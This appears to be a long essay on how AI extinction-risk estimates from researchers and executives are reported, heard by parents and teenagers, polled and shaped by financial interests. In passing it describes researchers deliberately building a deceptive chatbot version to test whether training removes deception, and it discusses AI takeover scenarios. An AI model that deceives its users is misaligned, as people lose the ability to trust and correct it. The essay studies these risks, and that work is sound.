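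The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines these errors. It gives Hubinger's number without the "more than", adds Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon. The article itself gives Hubinger's estimate correctly. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, paraphrases the date fairly, but it presents Coxon's report of what AI's builders believe as his own claim.

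These mistakes sometimes made a warning milder or narrower. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, also dropped "more than", which lowered the estimate. The article's summary then added "without proper safeguards", which wasn't in Hubinger's post. A reader might conclude that he thought proper safeguards were available and that the 10% applied only if companies neglected them, but he had said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan. Samuel Marks's warning became narrower when people shortened it. His full phrase, in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, was "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and a quotation that stops before the bracket leaves out the other outcomes he included.

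Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* puts the odds of human extinction at more than 10% without giving a time period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the decade in its first sentence but not in its headline.

Another problem with that headline comes from Hubinger's own wording. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he thought "it" was over 10% likely. Read literally, his figure is the chance that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it *will*. Most readers took him to mean the chance that it will, and they were probably right, but he didn't specify.

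Some outlets reported the estimate carefully. The headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware kept the "could", but it also kept the lower bound, the ten-year timeframe and the attribution to one researcher. Financial Express said that the estimate was personal rather than an official Anthropic forecast, that it concerned future systems and that no hard data supported it.

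### From a question to an answer

When a guest gives a probability on air, the outcome it refers to may be named only in the question. At an Axios event in September 2025, Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) told readers that p(doom) means the probability of things going wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity", but Amodei had not said that his 25% referred to that outcome.

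He also gave a 75% chance that things would go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. Decades of mass unemployment, or a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power, would hardly count as going "really, really well". So unless he was speaking loosely, his "badly" probably covers much more than extinction.

Other outlets supplied their own outcomes. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* had a headline about job losses and security risks, but the article described a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". The two articles and the Windows Central headline could give a reader three different forecasts based on the same original sentence.

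Reports of Dario Amodei's estimate have described the outcome in different ways. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In June 2025, Axios gave his p(doom) as 10% to 25% and told readers that AI's makers saw a one in ten, or maybe one in five, chance that it "wipes away our species". A year later, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him. A summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), gives his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse", though the phrase may be the summary's own. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, a newsletter article about the interview, gives the full range in its text but "a 25% collapse bet" in its subtitle.

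Something similar happened to Hinton. When BBC Radio 4 asked him about a potential AI apocalypse, he answered "10% to 20%", according to ZME Science. The Guardian's article, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), reported this as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. He may have mentioned the thirty years elsewhere in the interview. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* later attributed the Guardian's version to Hinton.

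In 2025, Hinton used the same range in an interview with CBS but named a different outcome. TechSpot quotes him as seeing a 10% to 20% chance "that these things will take over, but that's just a wild guess", and Fortune also described his warning as being about AI taking control of humans. In September 2026, Axios reported his 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction. If Hinton thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, the change hardly matters. If he is more like Maya, who thinks people would survive half of all takeovers, the change doubles his estimate of extinction. His answer on *Newsnight* that month suggests that he puts extinction at around 10%, so the extinction reports may have been close to his view, though nobody could have known that from the CBS interview.

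### In a ranked list

Shendruk includes a table that lists the jobs and p(doom) of five well-known people. Just before it, she defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so Amodei's 10% to 25% appears as an extinction estimate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is at the top with ">0%", which makes him look the least worried, but someone who believed 90% could give the same answer.

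The table also leaves out dates. It lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%. He gave that figure in 2023, and *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as adding that his estimate had been about 20% two years earlier. His estimate quadrupled in two years, so it may well have changed again in the next three. Shendruk takes the wide spread of p(doom)s as a sign that people are making them up, but some of it may come from people answering different questions in different years.

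Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that people mean different outcomes by "doom", but it then lists figures for Roman Yampolskiy, Elon Musk, Amodei and Hinton without saying which outcome each figure refers to.

### Who could have prevented it

Interviewers can prevent the most basic confusion by naming an outcome and a period in the question. Shane Legg's interviewer named only the outcome, but Victoria Krakovna's interviewer named both, as Derbyshire did on *Newsnight*. When Amodei told VandeHei that he hated the term, the obvious follow-up was to ask what he meant by "badly" and what period he had in mind.

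An interviewer should also accept that a guest may have no number. In March 2023, when CBS asked Hinton to put a number on the risk of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent". The transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* shows that he went on to call it "not inconceivable" and added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't happen. He worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". Many articles then reported "not inconceivable" without the rest, so his point about how people might respond was lost even though he had declined to give a number.

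Editors have less excuse than interviewers, because they aren't working live. Anyone writing about Hubinger's post could open it and check the name, the period and the "more than". Crediting his estimate to Coxon is a factual error, and an editor should correct it like any other. Someone compiling a list of estimates can add columns for the outcome, period and date, and write "not stated" where the speaker didn't say. Readers can then easily see that ranking the figures makes little sense.

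A speaker could reply, with good reason, that careless reporting is the reporter's fault. If speakers had to answer for every misquotation, anyone could silence them by misquoting them. Hubinger couldn't have foreseen that people would credit his figure to Coxon, or that a broadcaster would turn "over 10%" into "under 10%". He had also stated the outcome and the period his figure covered publicly in writing, where any editor could find them.

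Even when an editor is at fault, the speaker may also have done less than he should. Suppose a doctor knows that her hospital's messaging system cuts off long notes, and she still puts the warning about a patient's allergy in the last line. The hospital should fix the system, but until it does, she should put the allergy first, because doing so takes no extra effort and she knows the warning will otherwise be cut off.

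How much a speaker should do to prevent a misunderstanding depends on whether he can foresee it and how easily he can prevent it. Since at least 2025, anyone following the subject could see that reporters tend to take an undefined "doom" to mean extinction. Amodei told Chang that clips of his forecasts about jobs "always get cut out of context to three seconds", and that he had actually said he didn't know what would happen and was giving an order of magnitude. A speaker who expects to be cut this short should state the outcome right next to the percentage, so that a short clip includes both.

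Hubinger did that, but he put his reassurance about present models in a second post. International Business Times, citing the BBC, reports that more than 10 million people viewed the first. He should have expected many of them to miss the second, though nobody should expect him to have fitted everything into one sentence. The outcome and the period should come with the number, because without them readers can't tell what it refers to. Conditions and assumptions can follow in the next sentence if there is no room, though the founder of 15.ai fitted an outcome, a date and an expected human response into one short post.

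Speakers can also correct mistakes that have already spread. Hinton can't write to every outlet that has reported his takeover figure as an extinction figure, but he can say that he means takeover the next time someone asks. A speaker who can't say which outcome she means doesn't yet have an estimate to publish.

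## Speaking when lay and young people are listening

Even when a speaker names the outcome and the period, and editors print both correctly, most readers can't tell whether to believe the figure. Suppose one of Hubinger's colleagues has studied the question for years and puts the probability of extinction at 3%. She knows his arguments and thinks some of them are weak, so she gives his 10% estimate a tenth of the weight and moves to 3.7% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 10%). A nurse who has never thought about superintelligence has no estimate of her own. If she believes him at all, she may simply adopt his 10%. His post then influences the nurse much more than it influences the colleague, although only the colleague could check his reasoning.

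### Choosing between experts without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the nurse's problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe without the training to judge their reasons. The contradiction over p(doom) is extreme. Axios lists Yampolskiy at 99.99% alongside LeCun, who calls any guess a wild one but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

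Goldman thought a novice could still find some evidence about which expert to trust. She can watch the experts debate and notice that one keeps answering objections while the other ignores them, though this may only show who debates better. She can count the other experts on each side, but a guru's followers add no evidence if they would believe whatever the guru said. She can use degrees and job titles to judge what other specialists think of each expert, and she can ask who pays them.

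Goldman suspected that an expert's past record was often a novice's best evidence for whether to trust the expert. A novice who can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse can still see whether the sky goes dark on the day. If an astronomer has been right about several eclipses, she has good reason to believe him about the next one. She can't judge a forecast of human extinction this way, because no expert can have a record of correctly predicting one.

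In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative tried to use past records anyway. As a child he hid under his school desk in nuclear drills, and later he heard that nuclear winter and then climate change would end humanity. He is still alive after all these warnings, so he is "a little skeptical" of the new one. But the people who warned him about missiles weren't the people who now warn him about AI, and many of them were describing a risk, which can be real even if the disaster never happens. And however dangerous the past was, anyone alive to write a column would have seen every prediction of human extinction fail.

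He then did "what anyone might do" and asked an AI how AI could cause human extinction. He found some of the answers "scarily plausible". If he had asked for a probability, he might well have got the usual 10% and counted it as a second opinion. But, as Kauk suspects, the models' figure probably came from the experts he was trying to check.

### Ten per cent in a laboratory and on a flight

A hypothetical researcher can show how "10%" becomes what Axios described as laboratory shorthand for deep uncertainty. She thinks it 85% likely that superintelligence will be fairly easy to control, in which case she puts the chance of extinction at 1%. She thinks it 15% likely that control will be very hard, in which case she puts the chance at 60%. Her overall estimate is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 10%, though she doesn't think the risk is 10% in either case. If research settles how hard control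 is, her estimate will fall to 1% or jump to 60%.

For an airline, a 10% crash risk would mean that one flight in ten crashes. At an airport with 500 departures a day, that would be 50 crashes a day, and further study wouldn't change the rate unless engineers changed the planes. A drug with a 10% death rate would kill about ten of every hundred patients who took it.

The nurse may wrongly assume that the probability comes from counting past cases, but it's still reasonable for her to be alarmed. A passenger has good reason not to board a new aircraft if she learns that the engineers have no idea whether it is safe. She also has reason to ask for more testing, since that could settle the question. She might accept a 10% risk for a large enough benefit, as a patient might take a dangerous drug for an otherwise fatal disease. But unlike the passenger, who can refuse to board, the nurse can't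 opt out of a superintelligence.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, suggests that people may be overreacting. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*, giving the example of people who fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous. A nervous flyer can learn from accident rates that her fear is too large, but there are no comparable figures for superintelligence. Hammitt's point therefore explains why people fear AI, but doesn't show that their fear is excessive.

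### An alarm in the computer lab

Late one night in his first year at university, Bryan Cantrill and some friends walked into a room full of humanities students working on term papers. They announced that a virus had escaped from the computer science lab and told everyone to eject their disks. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room. Some lost work in the week before final exams, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed.

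Cantrill now builds computers, and he tells the story on his blog, The Observation Deck, to explain his anger at Coxon and Hubinger. He argues that nobody can understand all the technology they depend on, so the public has to trust people who know each field. Fear spreads faster than any evidence that comes after it, and soon the number of frightened experts seems to be evidence too. Experts should therefore be careful about what they claim, especially when they raise an alarm. He translates Hubinger's figure for parents as a more than 10% chance that AI would kill a newborn before the child started middle school. That is a fair translation, and hearing it might make a researcher think harder about whether he means what he posts.

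Cantrill was lying and Hubinger, as far as anyone can tell, was not. But the rule is also meant for honest experts, so the story is a better test if the student is honest. Suppose one of the computer science students had really seen signs of a virus and thought there was a 10% chance it would reach the machines next door. If he had said nothing and the term papers had vanished, the humanities students would have been just as furious, because they had relied on the people who understood computers and one of them had kept quiet.

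Cantrill would ask for better evidence before anyone spoke, and he quotes Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim suits a claim that someone wants others to accept as established better than it suits a warning, because proof that a superintelligence would kill people might not be available until one exists. Cantrill's criticism applies strongly to the "over 10%" estimate, but Hubinger needed no extraordinary evidence to say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

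The same rule should cover reassurance. Cantrill tells people who are hearing these fears for the first time that their "incredulity is warranted", partly because robots can't yet do the physical work that a takeover would need. Most of his readers can't judge whether a machine could get around that by persuading people to do the work. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* called the view that AI will lead to extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts". Perhaps few experts think extinction *will* happen, but half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. A novice could easily take "fringe" to mean that hardly any expert is worried.

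Cantrill's argument therefore supports careful warnings better than it supports silence. A hotel porter who smells smoke should wake the guests and tell them he smells smoke. He would abuse their trust if he went back to bed, or if he shouted that the staircase was on fire when he had only smelled smoke.

### What the polls asked

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI since 2023, and the answers depend heavily on the question. On 3 April that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Eleven days later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults. In that poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. People can be concerned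 about extinction because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible, and YouGov's question doesn't separate these reasons.

Concern then seems to have fallen for a while. YouGov's figure was 43% in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% on a nearly identical question a year later. Three polls followed Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported Public First's poll for Politico, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported the others.

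| Date | Adults polled | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| 14 April 2023 | 2,444 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within ten years | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
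| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned | MarketingProfs |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University |
| 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

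Within a month, a journalist could report that 73%, 63% or 33% of Americans feared extinction. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes the 26% who chose "moderate". Someone who thinks the risk is moderate may be no more worried than someone who told Quinnipiac she was "somewhat" concerned, and neither gave a probability.

Comparing answers to the same question over time can show whether opinion moved. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two polls were three years apart, so the change among liberals could have begun well before Coxon's posts. Quinnipiac asked in both March and late September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more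 harm, about the same as in March.

The split between liberals and conservatives is also troubling, because both groups had access to the same warnings and political leaning has no obvious bearing on whether a superintelligence would be safe. Donald Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and some people who can't check an expert's claim may be relying on politicians they trust.

Evidence about age is thin. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June and found that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021 and 39% in 2024 (Anadolu, *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Pew finished interviewing ten weeks before Coxon resigned, so neither he nor Hubinger can have caused the rise. Worry about jobs is a likelier cause, since 73% of the under-30s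 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

In the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views didn't closely follow age in a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. The Pulse of NH breaks down the answers about extinction by party but not by age. The Blaze asked Politico for demographic details but got no reply by its deadline. None of these polls included people under 18.

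### Present harms and the charge of violence

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from what AI is already doing. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) complains that extinction has "monopolized public discourse" while young people worry about work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, the Zurich political scientists, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Then they measured how much the readers worried about each kind of harm.

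The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. People worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. The polls taken after Coxon's resignation show a similar pattern. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, roughly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

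This is good evidence that a reader can worry about AI catastrophe and present harms at once. It doesn't settle whether a legislator with limited time will spend it on superintelligence or on discrimination by hiring software. The experiment also used headlines and didn't test the effect of an expert's p(doom). But anyone who asks Hubinger to keep quiet for the sake of present harms would need some evidence that talk of catastrophe displaces concern about them, and Hoes and Gilardi looked for that evidence and found none.

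The charge that apocalyptic language contributes to violence is more serious but has less evidence. Abrams (2026) makes it in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, written two months before Coxon resigned and after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group whose leader came to see AI as a threat, and draws parallels with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse.

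These cases suggest that a few violent people believe in an AI apocalypse. They don't show that warnings made anyone violent who would otherwise have been peaceful, and Abrams claims only that the rhetoric "may be worsening" a trend. A third of American adults see a high risk of extinction, and almost none of them attack anyone. But even a few attackers can kill people, so a speaker has good reason to condemn violence and to avoid portraying individual executives as murderers. He can do both and still give his estimate, and Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks.

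### Parents, therapists and teenagers

Molly Kinder read the warnings on her phone one September morning in Washington, while walking home after dropping her children at school. She stopped a block from the school, then cleared her morning to write about her fear on X. Kinder had worked at the Brookings Institution and runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs, so she knew the subject, but she said she had reacted as a mother. Shammas (2026) told her story for CNN in *Parents confront a new fear*, and Vesti.bg carried the report in Bulgarian as *Майките срещу AI*.

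Other parents in the report responded differently. A writer near Philadelphia described the worry as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind and tried to focus on her three-year-old. A mother from North Carolina went to Congress with campaigners who want to halt the most advanced AI. She showed staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and ended every meeting in tears. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, worried more about what technology already does to children's education and mental health.

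CNN's report shows how deeply the warnings affected some parents, but not how many, because a reporter on this subject will look for frightened parents. The polls suggest that much concern is milder. In April 2023, 46% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race, but Rethink Priorities estimated that same month that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI.

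In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jenny and Justin Matthews, therapists who treat anxiety, said that more of their clients were anxious about AI, but they gave no numbers. Justin Matthews thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about jobs. The article opens with Coxon's resignation, but the two college students it quotes worried about people's reliance on AI and about privacy. Justin Matthews also said that predictions of extinction can contribute to anticipatory anxiety, in which people dwell on something that hasn't happened and lose touch with the friends and family around them.

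The literature on younger children is mostly advice. In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) say that a 10-year-old can't tell a disagreement within the AI industry from "The world is ending". They warn that an adult who answers "Don't worry about it" teaches the child to take her worries elsewhere. They suggest asking what she has heard and which part bothers her, because the real fear is often smaller than the headline. This is sensible, but McNall founded a company that provides such programmes to schools, and neither writer offers measurements.

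No published study appears to have measured how adolescents react to claims that AI could cause human extinction. The nearest comparison is a 2021 climate anxiety survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, by Caroline Hickman and colleagues. In that survey, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their government was responding badly.

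The survey makes it plausible that a global threat can weigh on young people's daily lives, but it can't show that AI warnings do. Climate change has measured effects, and some of the respondents had lived through floods or extreme heat. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether warnings had caused the distress, or whether anger at governments was a cause or a result of it. They also didn't question anyone under 16, and a 10-year-old may react quite differently.

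### Fear of the number and fear of the news

If a parent is frightened after reading that AI could kill her children, it matters whether the percentage or the warning frightened her. Coxon's posts contained no percentage and had by far the larger audience. News coverage often combined his warning with Hubinger's figure, so nobody can separate their effects. But none of the parents in CNN's report attributed her fear to a percentage, and Bernard and McNall open their article with a 2014 warning from Stephen Hawking that didn't include a percentage.

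A number can also calm people. A 14-year-old, Ella, might hear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and take the odds to be about even. She may feel a little better when she learns that a worried expert says "over 10%". The same figure might frighten her brother, who had assumed it was all science fiction. It is not known which reaction is more common. A date may do more harm than either number, because Ella can work out from "by the end of the decade" that she may not live to finish university.

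Most of the distress therefore bears on whether to warn people at all, and the public's right to know is a strong reason to warn them. Anyone who objects specifically to stating a number has to show that it causes more distress than an honest warning in words would. No such evidence exists yet, though a frightened child could plausibly find a guess harder to put aside when it is given as a percentage, because a percentage sounds like a measurement.

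### What a speaker owes the young

Young people have the most years to lose. If everyone died tomorrow, a 15-year-old who would have lived to 80 would lose 65 years, and a 70-year-old who would have lived to 85 would lose 15. Young people would also face any lasting danger for longer. If the chance of extinction were a steady 1% a year, the teenager would have a 48% chance of dying that way before 80, and the older person a 14% chance before 85. The true risk is unlikely to be steady, but these differences give young people a particularly strong claim to honest information about what others are building.

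They can also do the least about it. Ella can't vote, buy shares or resign from an AI company. Information helps people mainly when they can act on it, so a frightening estimate may scare her and do her little good. That would be a good reason for a teacher to wait before raising p(doom) with a class of 10-year-olds, but it is a poor reason for Hubinger to stay silent, because the adults who can act for Ella need to hear him. Ella also has some influence of her own. At 17 she may be choosing what to study, and she can argue with her parents about how they vote.

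A child will probably see the figure in a social media feed, with no adult or further text to explain it. If she uses a chatbot for homework, she may conclude that it could kill her. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios, today's systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. But a child who saw only Hubinger's first post, and not his reassurance about present models, may have become afraid of those models even though he doesn't consider them dangerous.

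Keeping an estimate from adults because it would upset them is paternalistic, like the old practice of hiding cancer diagnoses from patients, though keeping it from a small child for a while can be good parenting. A post on X reaches both adults and children. If speakers had to say only what was suitable for a 10-year-old, nobody could warn the public about war or disease, so it has to be mostly parents and teachers who decide what a young child hears and when.

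The speaker still has a duty of care to avoid harm he can foresee and easily prevent. Adults lose nothing they need if he puts the reassurance about present systems next to the warning and leaves out vivid descriptions of how people might die. He owes more when he has chosen a young audience. Suppose a researcher visits a school and a 17-year-old asks for his p(doom). If he has one, he shouldn't pretend otherwise, but he should be ready to stay after class and find out what the students think he meant.

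## What the speaker's job and interests add

One of the students might ask who pays the researcher. If he owns shares in an AI company, his figure is weaker evidence of what he believes, though the shares don't make it wrong. Suppose she starts out thinking he is equally likely to be privately worried or relaxed, and that a worried man has an 80% chance of giving a high figure. If a high figure would profit him, a relaxed man might have a 40% chance of giving one too, so hearing it should make her 67% confident that he is worried. If he had nothing to gain, a relaxed man might have only a 10% chance of giving a high figure, and she could be 89% confident. In both cases she has learned only about his beliefs, not yet about superintelligence.

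### Four kinds of speaker

| Speaker | What they may know | What a high figure may bring | What a low figure may bring | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company | How unreleased models behave; what colleagues say in private | Influence on the company or the law, but trouble at work | An easier working life and a safer share price | Role, shares, when the shares vest, whether the company approved the statement |
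| Chief executive | The same, plus the company's plans and finances | A product that looks powerful, but stricter regulation | Calmer customers and regulators, but more blame after an accident | Size of stake, whether the figure is the company's, what level of risk would make the company stop |
| Independent academic | The research literature and its weak points | Attention and grants, but some colleagues' ridicule | Respectability, perhaps industry funding | Grants, consulting, shares, books on the subject |
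| Campaigner or author | The arguments and the usual objections, often after years of work | Donations and book sales, but a reputation as a crank | A wider hearing, but the loss of supporters | Funders, salary, what they are selling |

An employee can know a lot that outsiders don't. In 2023 a reporter for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* watched Hubinger plan a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that would deceive its users. His team wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Few outsiders could have run that test on such a capable model.

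Amodei and his six co-founders together had stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Listeners assume that a chief executive owns shares, though perhaps not on this scale. They would learn more if Amodei told them what probability of catastrophe would make him stop.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers in Gothenburg, doesn't sell AI. In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next 100 years at around 10%. He gave a figure because he thinks people hear "very small" when someone calls a risk "nonzero". But he has written books about threats to humanity, so it would be awkward for him to decide that this one is minor.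 It would be far more awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who put their forecast in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the title also makes their position clear to readers.

### The charge of advertising

A warning can be sincere and still help sell the product. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to persuade investors that they own the most powerful technology in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the warnings are part of the pitch whether or not anyone intends it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also argues that insiders who predict extinction are telling investors how important their own work is.

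*Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a Swedish column in Dagens PS, argues that the precision of "ten per cent" is itself the sales pitch, and compares it to a stock analyst's price target. One Swedish outlet picked out the 44 shares with the highest targets, and a year later none had reached its target. The comparison illustrates false confidence well, but it is less apt for a figure as loose as "over 10%".

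The timing looks suspicious, because Hubinger posted about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price. So the warnings didn't scare investors away, but it is harder to tell whether they attracted any. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares. If talk of extinction raised the price at all, ordinary financial news had a much larger effect.

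Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages for the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. These warnings are poor evidence of marketing, because the law requires companies to disclose such risks, and a company that left out a danger its own staff discuss in public would risk lawsuits. But Boston 25 News adds that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks, which does turn the danger into a reason to buy the shares.

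Coxon's resignation is the best evidence on the other side. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still owns shares in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to beat competitors. This supports his sincerity, but not Hubinger's, since Hubinger kept his job.

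Frightening the public also carries political risks. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, and companies do not normally market a product by giving legislators reasons to ban it. Sam Altman told Fortune that it would be unwise for OpenAI to sell shares in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves unclear whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted Altman to announce one he had already planned.

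Several of these people were worried about AI before they had a commercial interest in it. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. In an essay for CSER, a Cambridge research centre, the philosopher Huw Price recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in about 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. He later invested in Anthropic, so he would now have to disclose an interest he didn't have then.

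Most leaders of other technology companies play down the danger of AI, which is some evidence against the idea that quoting odds of extinction helps sell it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called them overhyped. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a start-up looking for investors may gain more from seeming dangerous than a company that already has billions of customers.

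Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that his concerns were genuine, but he would say that even if they weren't. Better evidence is that his figure has stayed between 10% and 25% since 2023, while the value of his company rose from $183 billion in November 2025 to about $1.3 trillion a year later. He doesn't seem to have adjusted it to suit investors. This points more to a sincere belief that has turned out to be commercially useful than to a campaign. A listener should still discount the figure somewhat, because people hold on to a belief more easily when they profit from it.

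### Saying 10% and building it anyway

Defector, a sports and culture site, complains that nearly everyone in the AI industry who predicts doom, except Coxon, keeps working at the companies that are supposed to cause it. Its writer suspects that these people want the public to accept AI as inevitable. Coxon doesn't want that. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he was hopeful about agreements between companies and suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

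Häggström puts the moral objection more carefully in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was about to release the language model GPT-5.

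Häggström lists three differences, each of which he thinks gives Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers. But superintelligence might also do far more good than saving five minutes. At a 10% risk, building it would kill 800 million of the world's eight billion people on average. To offset that, it would have to save about 890 million people in the other 90% of outcomes, roughly as many as die in 15 years. Somebody who expects AI to cure most diseases could believe that. But a company that waited until it knew how to control superintelligence would only delay those cures, just as the taxi would still cross the bridge if it waited five minutes.

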